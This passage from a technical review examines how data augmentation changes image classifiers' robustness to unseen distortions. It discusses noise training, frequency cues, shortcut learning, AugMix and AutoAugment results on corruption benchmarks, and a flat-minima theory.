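The noise-trained networks also failed on undistorted images, a strong example of networks learning only what they were shown. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast of images to 30% before adding one of eight levels of noise, including zero. The networks had therefore trained on some noise-free images at 30% contrast, yet they recognised only about 10% of noise-free images at full contrast.

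Training on many distortions did not make networks robust to one they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on all the distortions except one kind of noise. Both did well on everything they had trained on, but the network trained without uniform noise scored only 11.0% on it, and the network trained without salt-and-pepper noise scored only 13.6% on that. Networks trained specifically on the noise being tested scored about 80%.

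Training time complicates some of these comparisons. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on uniform noise and one other distortion, accuracy improved even on a few distortions absent from their training. But these networks trained for 200 epochs instead of 100. Doubling the training time on uniform noise alone raised accuracy on that noise from 80.3% to 89.8%, so the researchers warn that the longer training may explain much of the improvement. The two leave-one-out networks also trained for 200 epochs, so short training is less likely to explain their failure.

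Taori and colleagues found much the same on the full 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They trained several ResNet-50 networks on a few ImageNet-C corruptions each, and the networks were mostly robust only to the corruptions they had trained on, with some exceptions. Training on one corruption can also help with a closely related one. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) cites earlier work in which training on camera-shake blur helped with defocus blur, and vice versa.

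### Newer evidence on the same networks and on transformers

In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) reanalysed the errors that people and networks made in the 2018 experiments. They looked for imbalanced confusions, such as mistaking cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs and the networks in 54%, but the average imbalance in those pairs was more than three times as large for the networks. The networks' wrong answers were concentrated in a few categories, and the most common one changed from one distortion to another.

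Two groups of distortion-trained networks had imbalances no larger than people's, though still in fewer pairs, and were more accurate than people. In the 2018 data, the specialists outperformed people only on the distortions they had trained on, so the two groups' improvement probably also comes from distortions in their training.

This fits the view that training on a distortion fixes little beyond that distortion, but the evidence is indirect because Caglar and colleagues trained no new networks. They examined 15 newer systems, including CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. The errors of these systems were also more concentrated than people's. This finding partly describes how the systems fail on distorted images, but it doesn't show whether training them on one distortion would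 help or harm them on another.

*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) trains transformers on distorted images and reports that the resulting robustness carries over to other datasets. But the final test always uses the same distortion as training, so the result doesn't show whether transformers would do better than ResNet-50 on new distortions.

### Where the view is too strong

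Training a network on noise can also improve its accuracy on other distortions, contrary to a literal reading of this view. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued training it with Gaussian noise on half of the images in each batch. Its average accuracy on the blur, weather and digital corruptions of ImageNet-C rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

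They appear to have chosen the noise strength by its results on ImageNet-C, which would inflate the figure slightly. A version that drew its noise strengths from a preset list still reached 45.2%. The average may also hide losses on particular corruptions, as in Yin and colleagues' results. Even so, noise training helped with shifts other than noise.

Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiments used much stronger noise. The earlier networks also trained from scratch, and those trained only on noise never saw an undistorted image at full contrast. Any of these differences might matter, but the two sets of results don't show which ones do. The next view addresses why noise should help with some corruptions and harm others, which is a question about image frequencies.

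Networks can also learn an invariance that extends to new kinds of object. Biscione and Bowers trained convolutional networks on small images placed anywhere on a large black canvas. They then tested the networks on objects from other datasets, comparing the internal representation of each object with that of a moved copy. On their scale, 1 means the two representations are identical, and 0 means they are no more alike than those of two different objects. Untrained networks nearly always scored below 0.2, while the trained networks averaged 0.83.

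Biscione and Bowers (2021) extended this to rotation, scale, brightness, contrast and viewpoint in a companion study, *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*. Training on as few as 50 objects from ten classes produced strong invariance on new classes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks merely store altered examples.

Whether a network recognises letters in new positions seems to depend on how it was trained. In another experiment, Biscione and Bowers showed the letters T to Z only in the upper right quarter of the canvas and the letters A to S only in the rest. Although the training letters covered the whole canvas, the network recognised A to S only where they had appeared in training. A letter in the upper right could not be an A, so using position could help the network classify letters. When they left the upper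 right quarter empty during training instead, the network could partly recognise letters there.

So a network can generalize beyond its training examples, especially when they show every class under the full range of an alteration. But it mostly generalizes to new objects under a familiar alteration. The moved-digit experiment tests familiar objects under a new alteration, and the evidence for the view is stronger in that case.

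### From no help to harm

On its own, the view predicts no transfer from vertical to horizontal translations, rather than the negative transfer that Zhang and colleagues observed.

The failure to transfer between two kinds of noise cannot show that training on one lowers accuracy on the other. The network trained on undistorted images was already close to chance on both, so accuracy could hardly have fallen further.

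The network trained on rotation is a more useful case because its training images included both upright and rotated ones, so this was augmentation in the ordinary sense. It recognised 8.3% of blurred images, compared with 24.7% for the network trained only on undistorted greyscale images. Its accuracy on undistorted images fell by only 5 points, so a general loss of accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Geirhos and colleagues used a network trained on colour images as their baseline, and it also did better on blur than the rotation network, at 21.1%.

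The comparison still uses one network per condition. Only about a quarter of the rotation network's training images were upright, so it trained on fewer upright images in the same number of epochs. Longer training might have closed part of the gap.

The much larger falls in the noise rows of the table are weaker evidence that augmentation does harm, because those networks were trained on noisy images without any undistorted ones. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on equal shares of undistorted greyscale images and uniform noise, it scored 41.9% on rotation and 22.8% on blur, compared with 43.3% and 24.7% for the network trained on undistorted images alone. Keeping the undistorted images seems to have prevented nearly all the damage, although the network trained on both also had twice the training time.

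The view can explain harm only if the clean network has abilities that its training did not require and augmentation destroys them. A network trained on centred digits picks up some tolerance of horizontal movement as a by-product. When the weights change to fit vertically moved digits, $R_{\text{aug}}$ does not penalise the loss of that tolerance.

Biscione and Bowers provide evidence that such losses can happen. They trained networks on rendered 3D objects placed all over the canvas until accuracy reached at least 95%, then kept training them on the same objects in a single place. Accuracy across the whole canvas fell to 79.56%. Across their experiments, the networks' internal representations of an object and its moved copy also became less alike. They attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which new learning overwrites the weights that support an older ability.

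The experiment differs from augmentation because its further training removed the examples that had taught the ability, whereas augmentation keeps the clean images and adds others. The experiment therefore makes the premise plausible but does not show that vertically moved digits have this effect.

A direct test would train a network on clean digits and then make two copies of it. The first copy would continue training on clean digits, and the second would train for the same number of steps on both clean and vertically moved digits. If augmentation destroys an existing ability, accuracy on horizontally moved digits should fall in the second copy and hold steady in the first. Mu and Gilmer's leave-one-out experiment was close to this test but had no copy that continued on clean digits.

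A network trained from scratch on the mixture has no earlier ability to lose. Researchers would have to measure its accuracy on horizontally moved digits throughout training to see whether it rises and then falls or never reaches the baseline's level. If it never reached that level, this would mean that the added images had kept the ability from forming, rather than making the network forget it.

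One could also test where in the network the accuracy is lost by retraining only the last layer of both the augmented network and the baseline on a few horizontally moved digits. If the augmented network then matched the baseline's accuracy, its earlier layers must have kept the necessary information, and the fault was in how its last layer used it. If it remained less accurate, the earlier layers had probably lost that information. If forgetting is the cause, training methods that protect old abilities should reduce the harm.

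Even then, the premise would not be enough to predict which abilities are at risk. In the 2018 experiment, training on blur raised accuracy on low-contrast images from 14.2% to 39.8% and on phase noise from 28.3% to 46.6%, but lowered it on high-pass images from 16.1% to 11.9%. Interference alone does not explain why one augmentation would help with two unseen distortions and harm a third.

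## The view that augmentation changes which cues a network uses

Most images contain several cues, which are properties such as texture, outline or position that predict the label and that a network can use. If an augmentation spoils one cue, a network that relies on it gets the augmented images wrong, so training shifts weight to the others. The network may then fail under an unseen shift that spoils those other cues but leaves the first one intact.

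### A toy example

In this hypothetical example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and an image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both equal $y$. A linear classifier computes the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and uses its sign as the predicted label. Training adjusts the weights to make the score equal $y$ on every training image.

On clean images, this only requires $w_1+w_2=1$. Among the solutions, (1/2, 1/2) has the smallest sum of squares, and gradient descent on the squared error reaches it if the weights start at zero.

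Suppose vertical translation sets cue 1 to zero and horizontal translation sets cue 2 to zero. A vertically moved image is then $(0,y)$. To score $y$ on both clean and vertically moved images, the classifier needs $w_1+w_2=1$ and $w_2=1$, so augmentation forces the weights to $(0,1)$. On a horizontally moved image, $(y,0)$, augmentation therefore lowers the score from $y/2$, which has the right sign, to 0, which leaves accuracy at chance.

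A third cue that survives both translations softens the fall. The table gives each score as a multiple of $y$.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean | Moved vertically | Moved horizontally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cues, clean training | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two cues, vertical augmentation | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three cues, clean training | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Three cues, vertical augmentation | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

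With three cues, the network still answers correctly on horizontally moved images, but by a smaller margin. If every cue carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 at test time, accuracy on those images falls from 99% to 92% with three cues and from 92% to 50% with two.

The example can also produce an asymmetry like that of the convolutional network in the moved-digit experiment. Suppose cue 1 is twice as large as cue 2, so a clean image is $(2y,y)$ and the smallest weights are (2/5, 1/5). The clean classifier then scores $4y/5$ on horizontally moved images but only $y/5$ on vertically moved ones. Either augmentation lowers the score on the other direction to zero, so vertical augmentation causes a much larger drop. This explanation was made after the fact, but it implies that the clean network should be more accurate on horizontally moved digits than on vertically moved ones, which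 can be checked on that network alone.

### What a vertical translation leaves intact

Real translations change some properties of an image and preserve others, rather than setting cues to zero. Here is an L-shaped figure with the sum of each column underneath.

```
              image       moved down    moved right
             0 1 0 0       0 0 0 0       0 0 1 0
             0 1 0 0       0 1 0 0       0 0 1 0
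             0 1 1 0       0 1 0 0       0 0 1 1
             0 0 0 0       0 1 1 0       0 0 0 0

column sums  0 3 1 0       0 3 1 0       0 0 3 1
```

The row sums (1, 1, 2 and 0 from top to bottom) stay the same when the L moves to the right but change when it moves down. The column sums stay the same when it moves down but change when it moves to the right. So the row sums behave like cue 1 and the column sums like cue 2. The L shape itself, wherever it lies, behaves like the third cue.

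For a linear classifier with a convex loss, the link to column sums is exact if augmentation uses every vertical shift equally often and we make the simplifying assumption that images wrap around, so that whatever leaves at the bottom reappears at the top. Shifting the whole grid of pixel weights down a row then leaves $R_{\text{aug}}$ unchanged. Because the loss is convex, averaging the weights over all vertical shifts cannot raise $R_{\text{aug}}$. It also reduces the sum of squared weights, unless the weights were already equal down each column. The minimizer of $R_{\text{aug}}$ with the smallest sum of squared weights therefore gives every pixel in a column the same weight, so its score depends only on the column sums.

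Networks with hidden layers can use other cues, including the digit's shape. Zhang and colleagues did not test which cues their networks used. One possible test is to shuffle the pixels within each column of the test digits, which keeps the column sums but scrambles the row sums. If vertical augmentation makes a network rely on column sums, the augmented network should beat the clean baseline on these images and do worse than the baseline on digits with the pixels shuffled within each row.

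### Noise augmentation and image frequencies

The main evidence that augmentation changes which cues a network uses comes from experiments with noise, not translation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, first observed the trade-off that Yin and colleagues later studied. Adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both made networks more accurate on noise and many kinds of blur, but less accurate on fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

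Ford and colleagues also give a reason to expect the two methods to have similar effects. For a linear classifier that misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of noisy copies of an image, the nearest misclassified point is at distance

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is about 0.23, although a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 from the original. The networks they measured came close to this relation. Reducing errors in noise therefore tends to push the nearest errors further away, which is what adversarial training aims to do.

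Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with and without Gaussian noise. The table shows percent accuracy for each corruption, averaged over five severities.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, clean baseline | CIFAR-10, noise-trained | ImageNet, clean baseline | ImageNet, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
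| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 42.1 | 67.9 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

The gain on glass blur is transfer, but the gain on shot noise barely counts as transfer because shot noise looks so much like Gaussian noise. Accuracy falls much more on fog and contrast than on unaltered images, so a general decline in accuracy cannot explain those losses.

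Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Natural images are mostly low-frequency, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so a larger share of it is high-frequency. They propose that training on noise teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones, which fog then disturbs.

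To see which frequencies a network is sensitive to, they drew a Fourier heat map:

1. Choose one wave pattern $U_{ij}$, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1.
2. Add it to each test image $X$ at a fixed strength $v$ and with a random sign $r$, giving $X+rvU_{ij}$. In colour images, do this separately for each colour channel.
3. Record the share of these images that the network gets wrong.
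4. Colour the point $(i,j)$ on a map by that error rate, with the lowest frequencies in the middle, and repeat for the other waves.

The clean baseline made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. In a related test on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues added random noise of a fixed total strength, restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies. In this test, the clean baseline made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

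These maps measure a network's sensitivity, but they don't show which cues it uses to recognise an object. A more direct test put a filter in front of the network. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, forced the CIFAR-10 network to use low-frequency cues. Its accuracy rose from 72.7% to 89.3% on Gaussian blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on low contrast. On ImageNet, a high-pass filter had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on low contrast, but fell on every kind of noise and blur.

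The filter experiments are good evidence that the frequencies available to a network influence which corruptions it can handle. But on CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog and contrast by only about half as much as noise training did, so something besides a preference for low frequencies may contribute to the drop from noise training.

Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the average by the same proportion, so it weakens all frequencies alike. Yin and colleagues class it as a low-frequency corruption because they look at the difference between the altered image and the original, which in this case is a faint copy of the image and therefore mostly low-frequency. A network that has learned to ignore faint patterns as noise might also ignore an object made faint by low contrast or fog, whatever the object's frequencies.

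### The fog-noise result

Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with fog's frequencies, giving each wave in the noise a random strength that matched, on average, its strength in the fog corruption. This training made the network less accurate at every level of fog, so frequency alone does not determine whether augmentation helps.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
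| Clean baseline | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

They reply that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of the content of natural images is in low frequencies. As evidence, they trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy dropped much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

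The asymmetry is real, but it is a weak defence. It could explain why training on fog noise failed to help, if the network could not give up low-frequency information, but it does not explain a loss of 28 points on severe fog. The network did learn from the training, since its heat map showed that it had become more robust to low-frequency waves.

Fog noise matches fog only in the average strength of each wave. It doesn't reproduce how the waves line up, which gives fog its smooth patches, and it doesn't make the object paler. The result therefore suggests that frequency doesn't fully describe the relevant cues, but it doesn't count against the broader idea that networks switch cues. Fog noise may have made the network switch to a cue that real fog spoils. However, this explanation would fit almost any result unless there were an independent way to identify that cue.

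### How augmentation changes what a network learns first

In the toy example, augmentation makes one cue useless. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) shows theoretically that augmentation can also change which cues a network learns by making some easier to learn than others. In its example, a network learns to recognise cows from photographs in which most cows face right. The network may learn what right-facing cows look like and memorise the few that face left. Adding mirror images makes both views equally common.

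In their mathematical version, each image is a set of patches. One patch contains one of $K$ useful features, and feature $k$ appears in a fraction $\rho_k$ of the images. Another patch contains strong random noise, different in every image, which the network can use to memorise that image. The network has one layer of trainable filters.

Let $g$ be the strength of a filter's response to feature $k$. Early in training it grows roughly as

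$$\frac{dg}{dt}=\rho_k\,g^{\,q-1}$$

where $q\geq 3$ depends on the network's activation function. If $g$ starts at a small value $\sigma_0$, learning the feature takes a time of about $1/(\rho_k\sigma_0^{q-2})$. Memorising an image by its noise takes about $n/(\sigma_\xi^{q}\sigma_0^{q-2})$, where $n$ is the number of training images and $\sigma_\xi$ is the strength of the noise. Memorising therefore wins the race when

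$$\rho_k\ll\frac{\sigma_\xi^{q}}{n}$$

Once the network has memorised an image, the loss on it is small, so training stops strengthening the rare feature.

Shen and colleagues prove that ordinary training can fit every training image and still misclassify about half of the new images with rare features. If one feature appears in half of the images and rare features share the rest, the overall error rate is about 25%. When augmentation makes all the features equally common, the error rate is close to zero.

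The proof assumes an unusual activation function, images with far more dimensions than there are training examples, and an augmentation that turns each feature exactly into another. It also measures error as soon as the network fits all the training images, so it does not rule out that longer training would pick up the rare features.

The theorems are about augmentation that helps, but the same mechanism can also lower accuracy. If augmentation makes some cues more common or easier to learn, the network may fit its training images before it learns a cue that takes longer, which it would otherwise have learned. Shen and colleagues observed something like this in an experiment with artificial images 15 pixels long, where the useful feature could appear at any pixel. They started with a balanced training set and added more correctly labelled images with the feature at the third pixel. Unless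 the background noise was very strong, accuracy on balanced test images stayed the same or fell. The added images were new examples, not altered copies, but the experiment shows that extra data can lower accuracy even when the labels are correct and the network is convolutional.

Another of their experiments shows that a small change to the training images can affect which cue a network uses. They added a row of random pixels to CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. During training they moved only this row, by up to two pixels at random. The row still indicated the label, because it never left its half of the image, yet accuracy on test images without the row improved. Moving the row made it harder to learn, so the network learned more about the animals. The same change would presumably have lowered accuracy on test images that kept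 the row but obscured the animals.

### Replacing one shortcut with another

Researchers who plant cues in images, as Shen and colleagues did, do not have to guess afterwards which ones a network used. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) used this method to study shortcuts, which are cues that work in training but can mislead elsewhere. The task in their UrbanCars dataset is to classify a car as urban or country. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the car's type in 95% of training images.

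A ResNet-50 with standard training recognised 82.3% of cars when only the background was misleading and 86.4% when only the second object was. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised accuracy with a misleading object to 91.8% but lowered accuracy with a misleading background to 51.6%. CutMix also blends the two images' labels, so it is not strictly data augmentation. CF+F, an augmentation aimed at shortcuts, raised accuracy with a misleading object to 97.2% but slightly lowered accuracy with a misleading background, to 80.8%.

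The effects were much weaker on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found that many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, which networks learn to associate with cartons. Augmenting with style transfer, which changes textures, lowered accuracy on watermarked photographs from 51.0% to 50.0% and on ordinary photographs by half a point. With this augmentation, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, a difference of three images among the 50 carton photographs in the validation set. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the network, which may have limited the effect.

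Li and colleagues describe such results as one shortcut amplifying another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that a network need not rely more on the second shortcut for accuracy to fall. Alavi's linear model has a genuine cue, the core, and several shortcuts. With logistic regression and unlimited data, the strength of shortcut $j$ is

$$s_j=\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$$

where $\rho_j$ is now the share of training images in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The model adds the strengths of the cues that point to the right answer, subtracts those of the cues that point to the wrong one, and is correct if the total is positive. Augmentation that replaces a shortcut at random removes it from the sum and leaves the other strengths as they were.

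Suppose the core has strength 2, the background 3 and a watermark 4. On an image where only the watermark is misleading, the total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the answer is right. Augmentation with random backgrounds removes the background's accidental support for the right answer, so the total falls to 2 − 4 = −2 and the answer is wrong. On images where both shortcuts mislead, the total improves from −5 to −2. Alavi proves that in this model, covering more shortcuts with augmentation never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of images, even though it can lower accuracy on other groups.

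Alavi tested this on ResNet-18 networks learning to tell cats from dogs, with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label in 95% of training images. When augmentation removed a shortcut that agreed with the label while another still disagreed with it, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. With augmentation against all four, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 0% to 70.9%.

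Accuracy fell less on photographs of birds, where the background and a watermark served as shortcuts. Training with random backgrounds lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Training with random watermarks lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy changed in the same directions for a vision transformer.

This is the most direct evidence that losing a cue can cause negative transfer, because Alavi controlled the cues and compared networks with and without each augmentation. The harm might be smaller elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the shifts in these experiments made shortcuts indicate the wrong answer, whereas fog or translation may only make a cue less clear. Second, Alavi altered every training image, while ordinary augmentation usually keeps some originals. In simulations of the linear model with only half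 of the images altered, the shortcuts kept some weight and only 35% of the predicted falls in accuracy occurred.

### Changes inside the network

In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) confirmed that augmentation changes how networks represent even unaltered images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with eight augmentations, including rotation, noise and cropping, at several strengths, then recorded the networks' internal responses to 10,000 clean test images. Each network's responses form a cloud of points, one for each image. To compare two clouds, they centred them, scaled them to the same size, rotated one to fit the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference.

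Stronger augmentation moved the cloud further from that of the network without augmentation, and each type moved it in its own direction. The average angles between these directions ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees. Random directions in a space with so many dimensions would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so the effects of the augmentations overlapped somewhat but were mostly different. For noise added to a patch of the image, the change exceeded the difference between two random seeds only above a certain strength.

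This fits the view that different augmentations favour different cues. But He and colleagues did not measure accuracy on unseen shifts, and a change in the cloud does not show which cue a network has gained or lost.

Another measurement suggests that augmentation does not simply make a network discard information. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with and without small rotations, translations and changes of scale. They scored equivariance by how well a linear mapping could relate a layer's responses to an image to its responses to a transformed copy, and invariance by how similar the two sets of responses were without the mapping. In deep layers, augmentation raised the equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41.

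So the augmented network's responses varied less under the transformations and kept more information about them. Lin and colleagues tested only the kinds of transformation used in training. Measuring equivariance to horizontal moves after vertical augmentation alone would show whether a network loses information about the unseen direction.

Alavi's experiments suggest that earlier training affects whether a network loses a cue altogether or only gives it little weight in its last layer. For the bird photographs, Alavi started with a network trained on ImageNet. Retraining only its last layer on altered images brought accuracy on the worst-affected group to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For the cats and dogs, where the original network had learned from scratch, retraining the last layer reached only 19.0%, against 71.3% for the whole network. The original network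 had apparently never learned to represent the animals well enough.

### Keeping more cues in use

If the harm comes from losing cues, the remedy is to get the network to learn cues that survive both shifts. In the three-cue example, augmenting with both vertical and horizontal translations gives the weights (0, 0, 1), which work on every image. With only two cues, no weights fit all the images exactly, so the remedy requires a cue that survives both translations.

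Augmentation may not have to cover every shortcut. In Alavi's model, removing the strongest shortcuts is enough once the core outweighs the remaining ones combined. That still requires knowing which cues are shortcuts, and removing too few can lower accuracy. When Alavi planted eight shortcuts and augmented against four, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the other four could mislead the network.

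Li and colleagues suspected that a single last layer works poorly with several augmentations at once. Their alternative, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each augmentation and one for unaltered images. Another classifier estimates which kind of shift an image has undergone and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method raised accuracy from 28.4% to 90.8% when both shortcuts were misleading, and also improved it when only one was. On ImageNet, it did better on most measures than a single last layer trained with all the augmentations.

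The method needs a list of the shortcuts in advance and an augmentation for each, so these gains are mostly on shifts seen in training. Yin and colleagues drew a less demanding lesson from their results, which was to train with a wider variety of alterations and hope the network would also cope with unlisted ones.

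## The view that more varied augmentation solves the problem

On this view, changing the cues a network relies on lowers accuracy on another shift only when the augmentation covers one narrow family of alterations. A varied mixture spoils different cues in different images, so the network has to rely on cues that survive nearly all the alterations. Few of these cues should fail on an unseen shift.

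### How AutoAugment and AugMix build their mixtures

AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to search for a policy, a set of rules for altering images during training. Its operations include rotation, translation and posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels. The search selects policies for high accuracy on clean images, so any robustness to corruptions is a by-product.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, replaced the search with random choices. For each image $x$, AugMix does the following:

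1. Draw three chains $c_1,c_2,c_3$, each made of one to three random operations at random strengths, and apply each chain to $x$.
2. Average the three results with random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that sum to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image, using a random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

If $m$ is 0.4 and the chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the new image is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second and 12% third. Long chains of operations can distort an image badly, but blending keeps the result close to the original.

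AugMix also changes the training objective. It makes two mixed versions of each image and compares the network's label probabilities for the original, $p_0$, with those for the mixed versions, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The loss is

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j\,\|\,\bar p)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the three and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero only when the network gives the same probabilities for all three images, so it rewards invariance directly.

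### Results on the corruption benchmarks

Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C after removing its brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with the test corruptions. They also trained networks on all the corruptions they could apply except one, at a single severity, and tested each network on the corruption left out. The last column therefore comes from different networks in each row, and its figure for unaltered images is the average across those networks.

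| Test images | Clean baseline | AutoAugment | Trained on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 96.4% | 94.1% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 85.6% | 90.2% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 70.7% | 93.7% |

AutoAugment raised average accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 77.3% to 86.1%. It improved accuracy on fog and contrast, the two corruptions where noise training had lowered accuracy most. Accuracy fell only on pixelated images, and a general decline cannot explain that loss because accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. On ImageNet, AutoAugment raised accuracy on pixelated images by about 10 points but lowered it on zoom blur from 36.6% to 34.0%.

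Leaving out one corruption at a time gave similar results. Accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 omitted corruptions, whereas Geirhos and colleagues' networks had failed on omitted noise. The exception was brightness, where accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about as much as on unaltered images.

However, many of the omitted corruptions closely resembled ones in the training set. For example, a network tested on shot noise had trained on speckle noise and impulse noise. The gain on contrast is better evidence for the optimistic view, because fog was the only training corruption that obviously resembled it. In Mu and Gilmer's experiment, training on 30 other corruptions still lowered accuracy on striped digits by 16 points.

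AugMix has the best record. Hendrycks and colleagues removed more of the operations that overlap with the test corruptions than Yin and colleagues did, including changes of colour and sharpness. AugMix still improved accuracy on every CIFAR-10-C corruption at every severity, and on all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the parts of AugMix separately on a Wide ResNet.

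| Training | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.1% |
| AutoAugment without overlapping operations | 76.1% |
| One random chain per image | 83.0% |
| Random chains, mixed | 86.9% |
| Random chains, mixed, with the consistency term | 88.8% |

Random chains beat the learned policy by 7 points here, which suggests that variety matters more than a careful choice of operations. But on ImageNet-C, the learned policy did better than random ones. More mixing can also lower accuracy. Adding Mixup to AugMix reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 86.7%, possibly because some blended images no longer matched their labels.

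### The flat-minima theory

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025; published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026) offers a general theory of why augmentation helps. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights where the loss is low and stays low when the weights change a little.

Their condition is that augmentation also covers the close neighbourhood of the original image. If $\tilde x=x+\delta$ is an augmented image and $P(\tilde x\mid x)$ is its probability density, there must be some radius $\gamma>0$ such that

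$$P(x+\delta\mid x)>0\quad\text{for all }\|\delta\|\leq\gamma$$

In other words, every sufficiently small change to the pixels must have some chance of appearing in training.

The argument starts from the fact that a small change to an image can have the same effect on the output as a small change to the weights. If we treat the network as linear over small changes, a pixel change $\delta$ matches a weight change $\Delta$ when $J_x\delta=J_\theta\Delta$, where $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ contain the output's rates of change with respect to the pixels and the weights. So if the loss is zero throughout a neighbourhood of every training image, it is also zero throughout a neighbourhood of the weights, which makes the minimum flat.

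The last theorem turns flatness into an upper limit on the error under a shift:

$$E_{\text{shift}}<\hat E_{\text{aug}}+\tfrac12\mathrm{Div}+B(\gamma)$$

Here $\hat E_{\text{aug}}$ is the average loss on the augmented training images, and $\mathrm{Div}$ measures how much the shifted images differ from the original ones. $B(\gamma)$ shrinks as the covered neighbourhood grows. By the theorem, augmentation that meets the condition gives a tighter limit.

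A tighter limit does not guarantee a lower error. Augmentation also leaves $\mathrm{Div}$ unchanged, and half of $\mathrm{Div}$ equals 1 when the two kinds of image never coincide, so if no clean photograph is identical to a foggy one, the limit allows an error rate of 100%. The flatness theorem also may not apply to the solutions that training finds, because it compares the least flat perfect solutions with and without augmentation.

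The theory therefore allows overall robustness to improve while accuracy on one shift falls. Gaussian noise meets the condition almost exactly, apart from the clipping of pixel values. It raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. The theory does not apply to the moved-digit experiment, because moving a digit produces only a few new images and leaves most of the neighbourhood empty.

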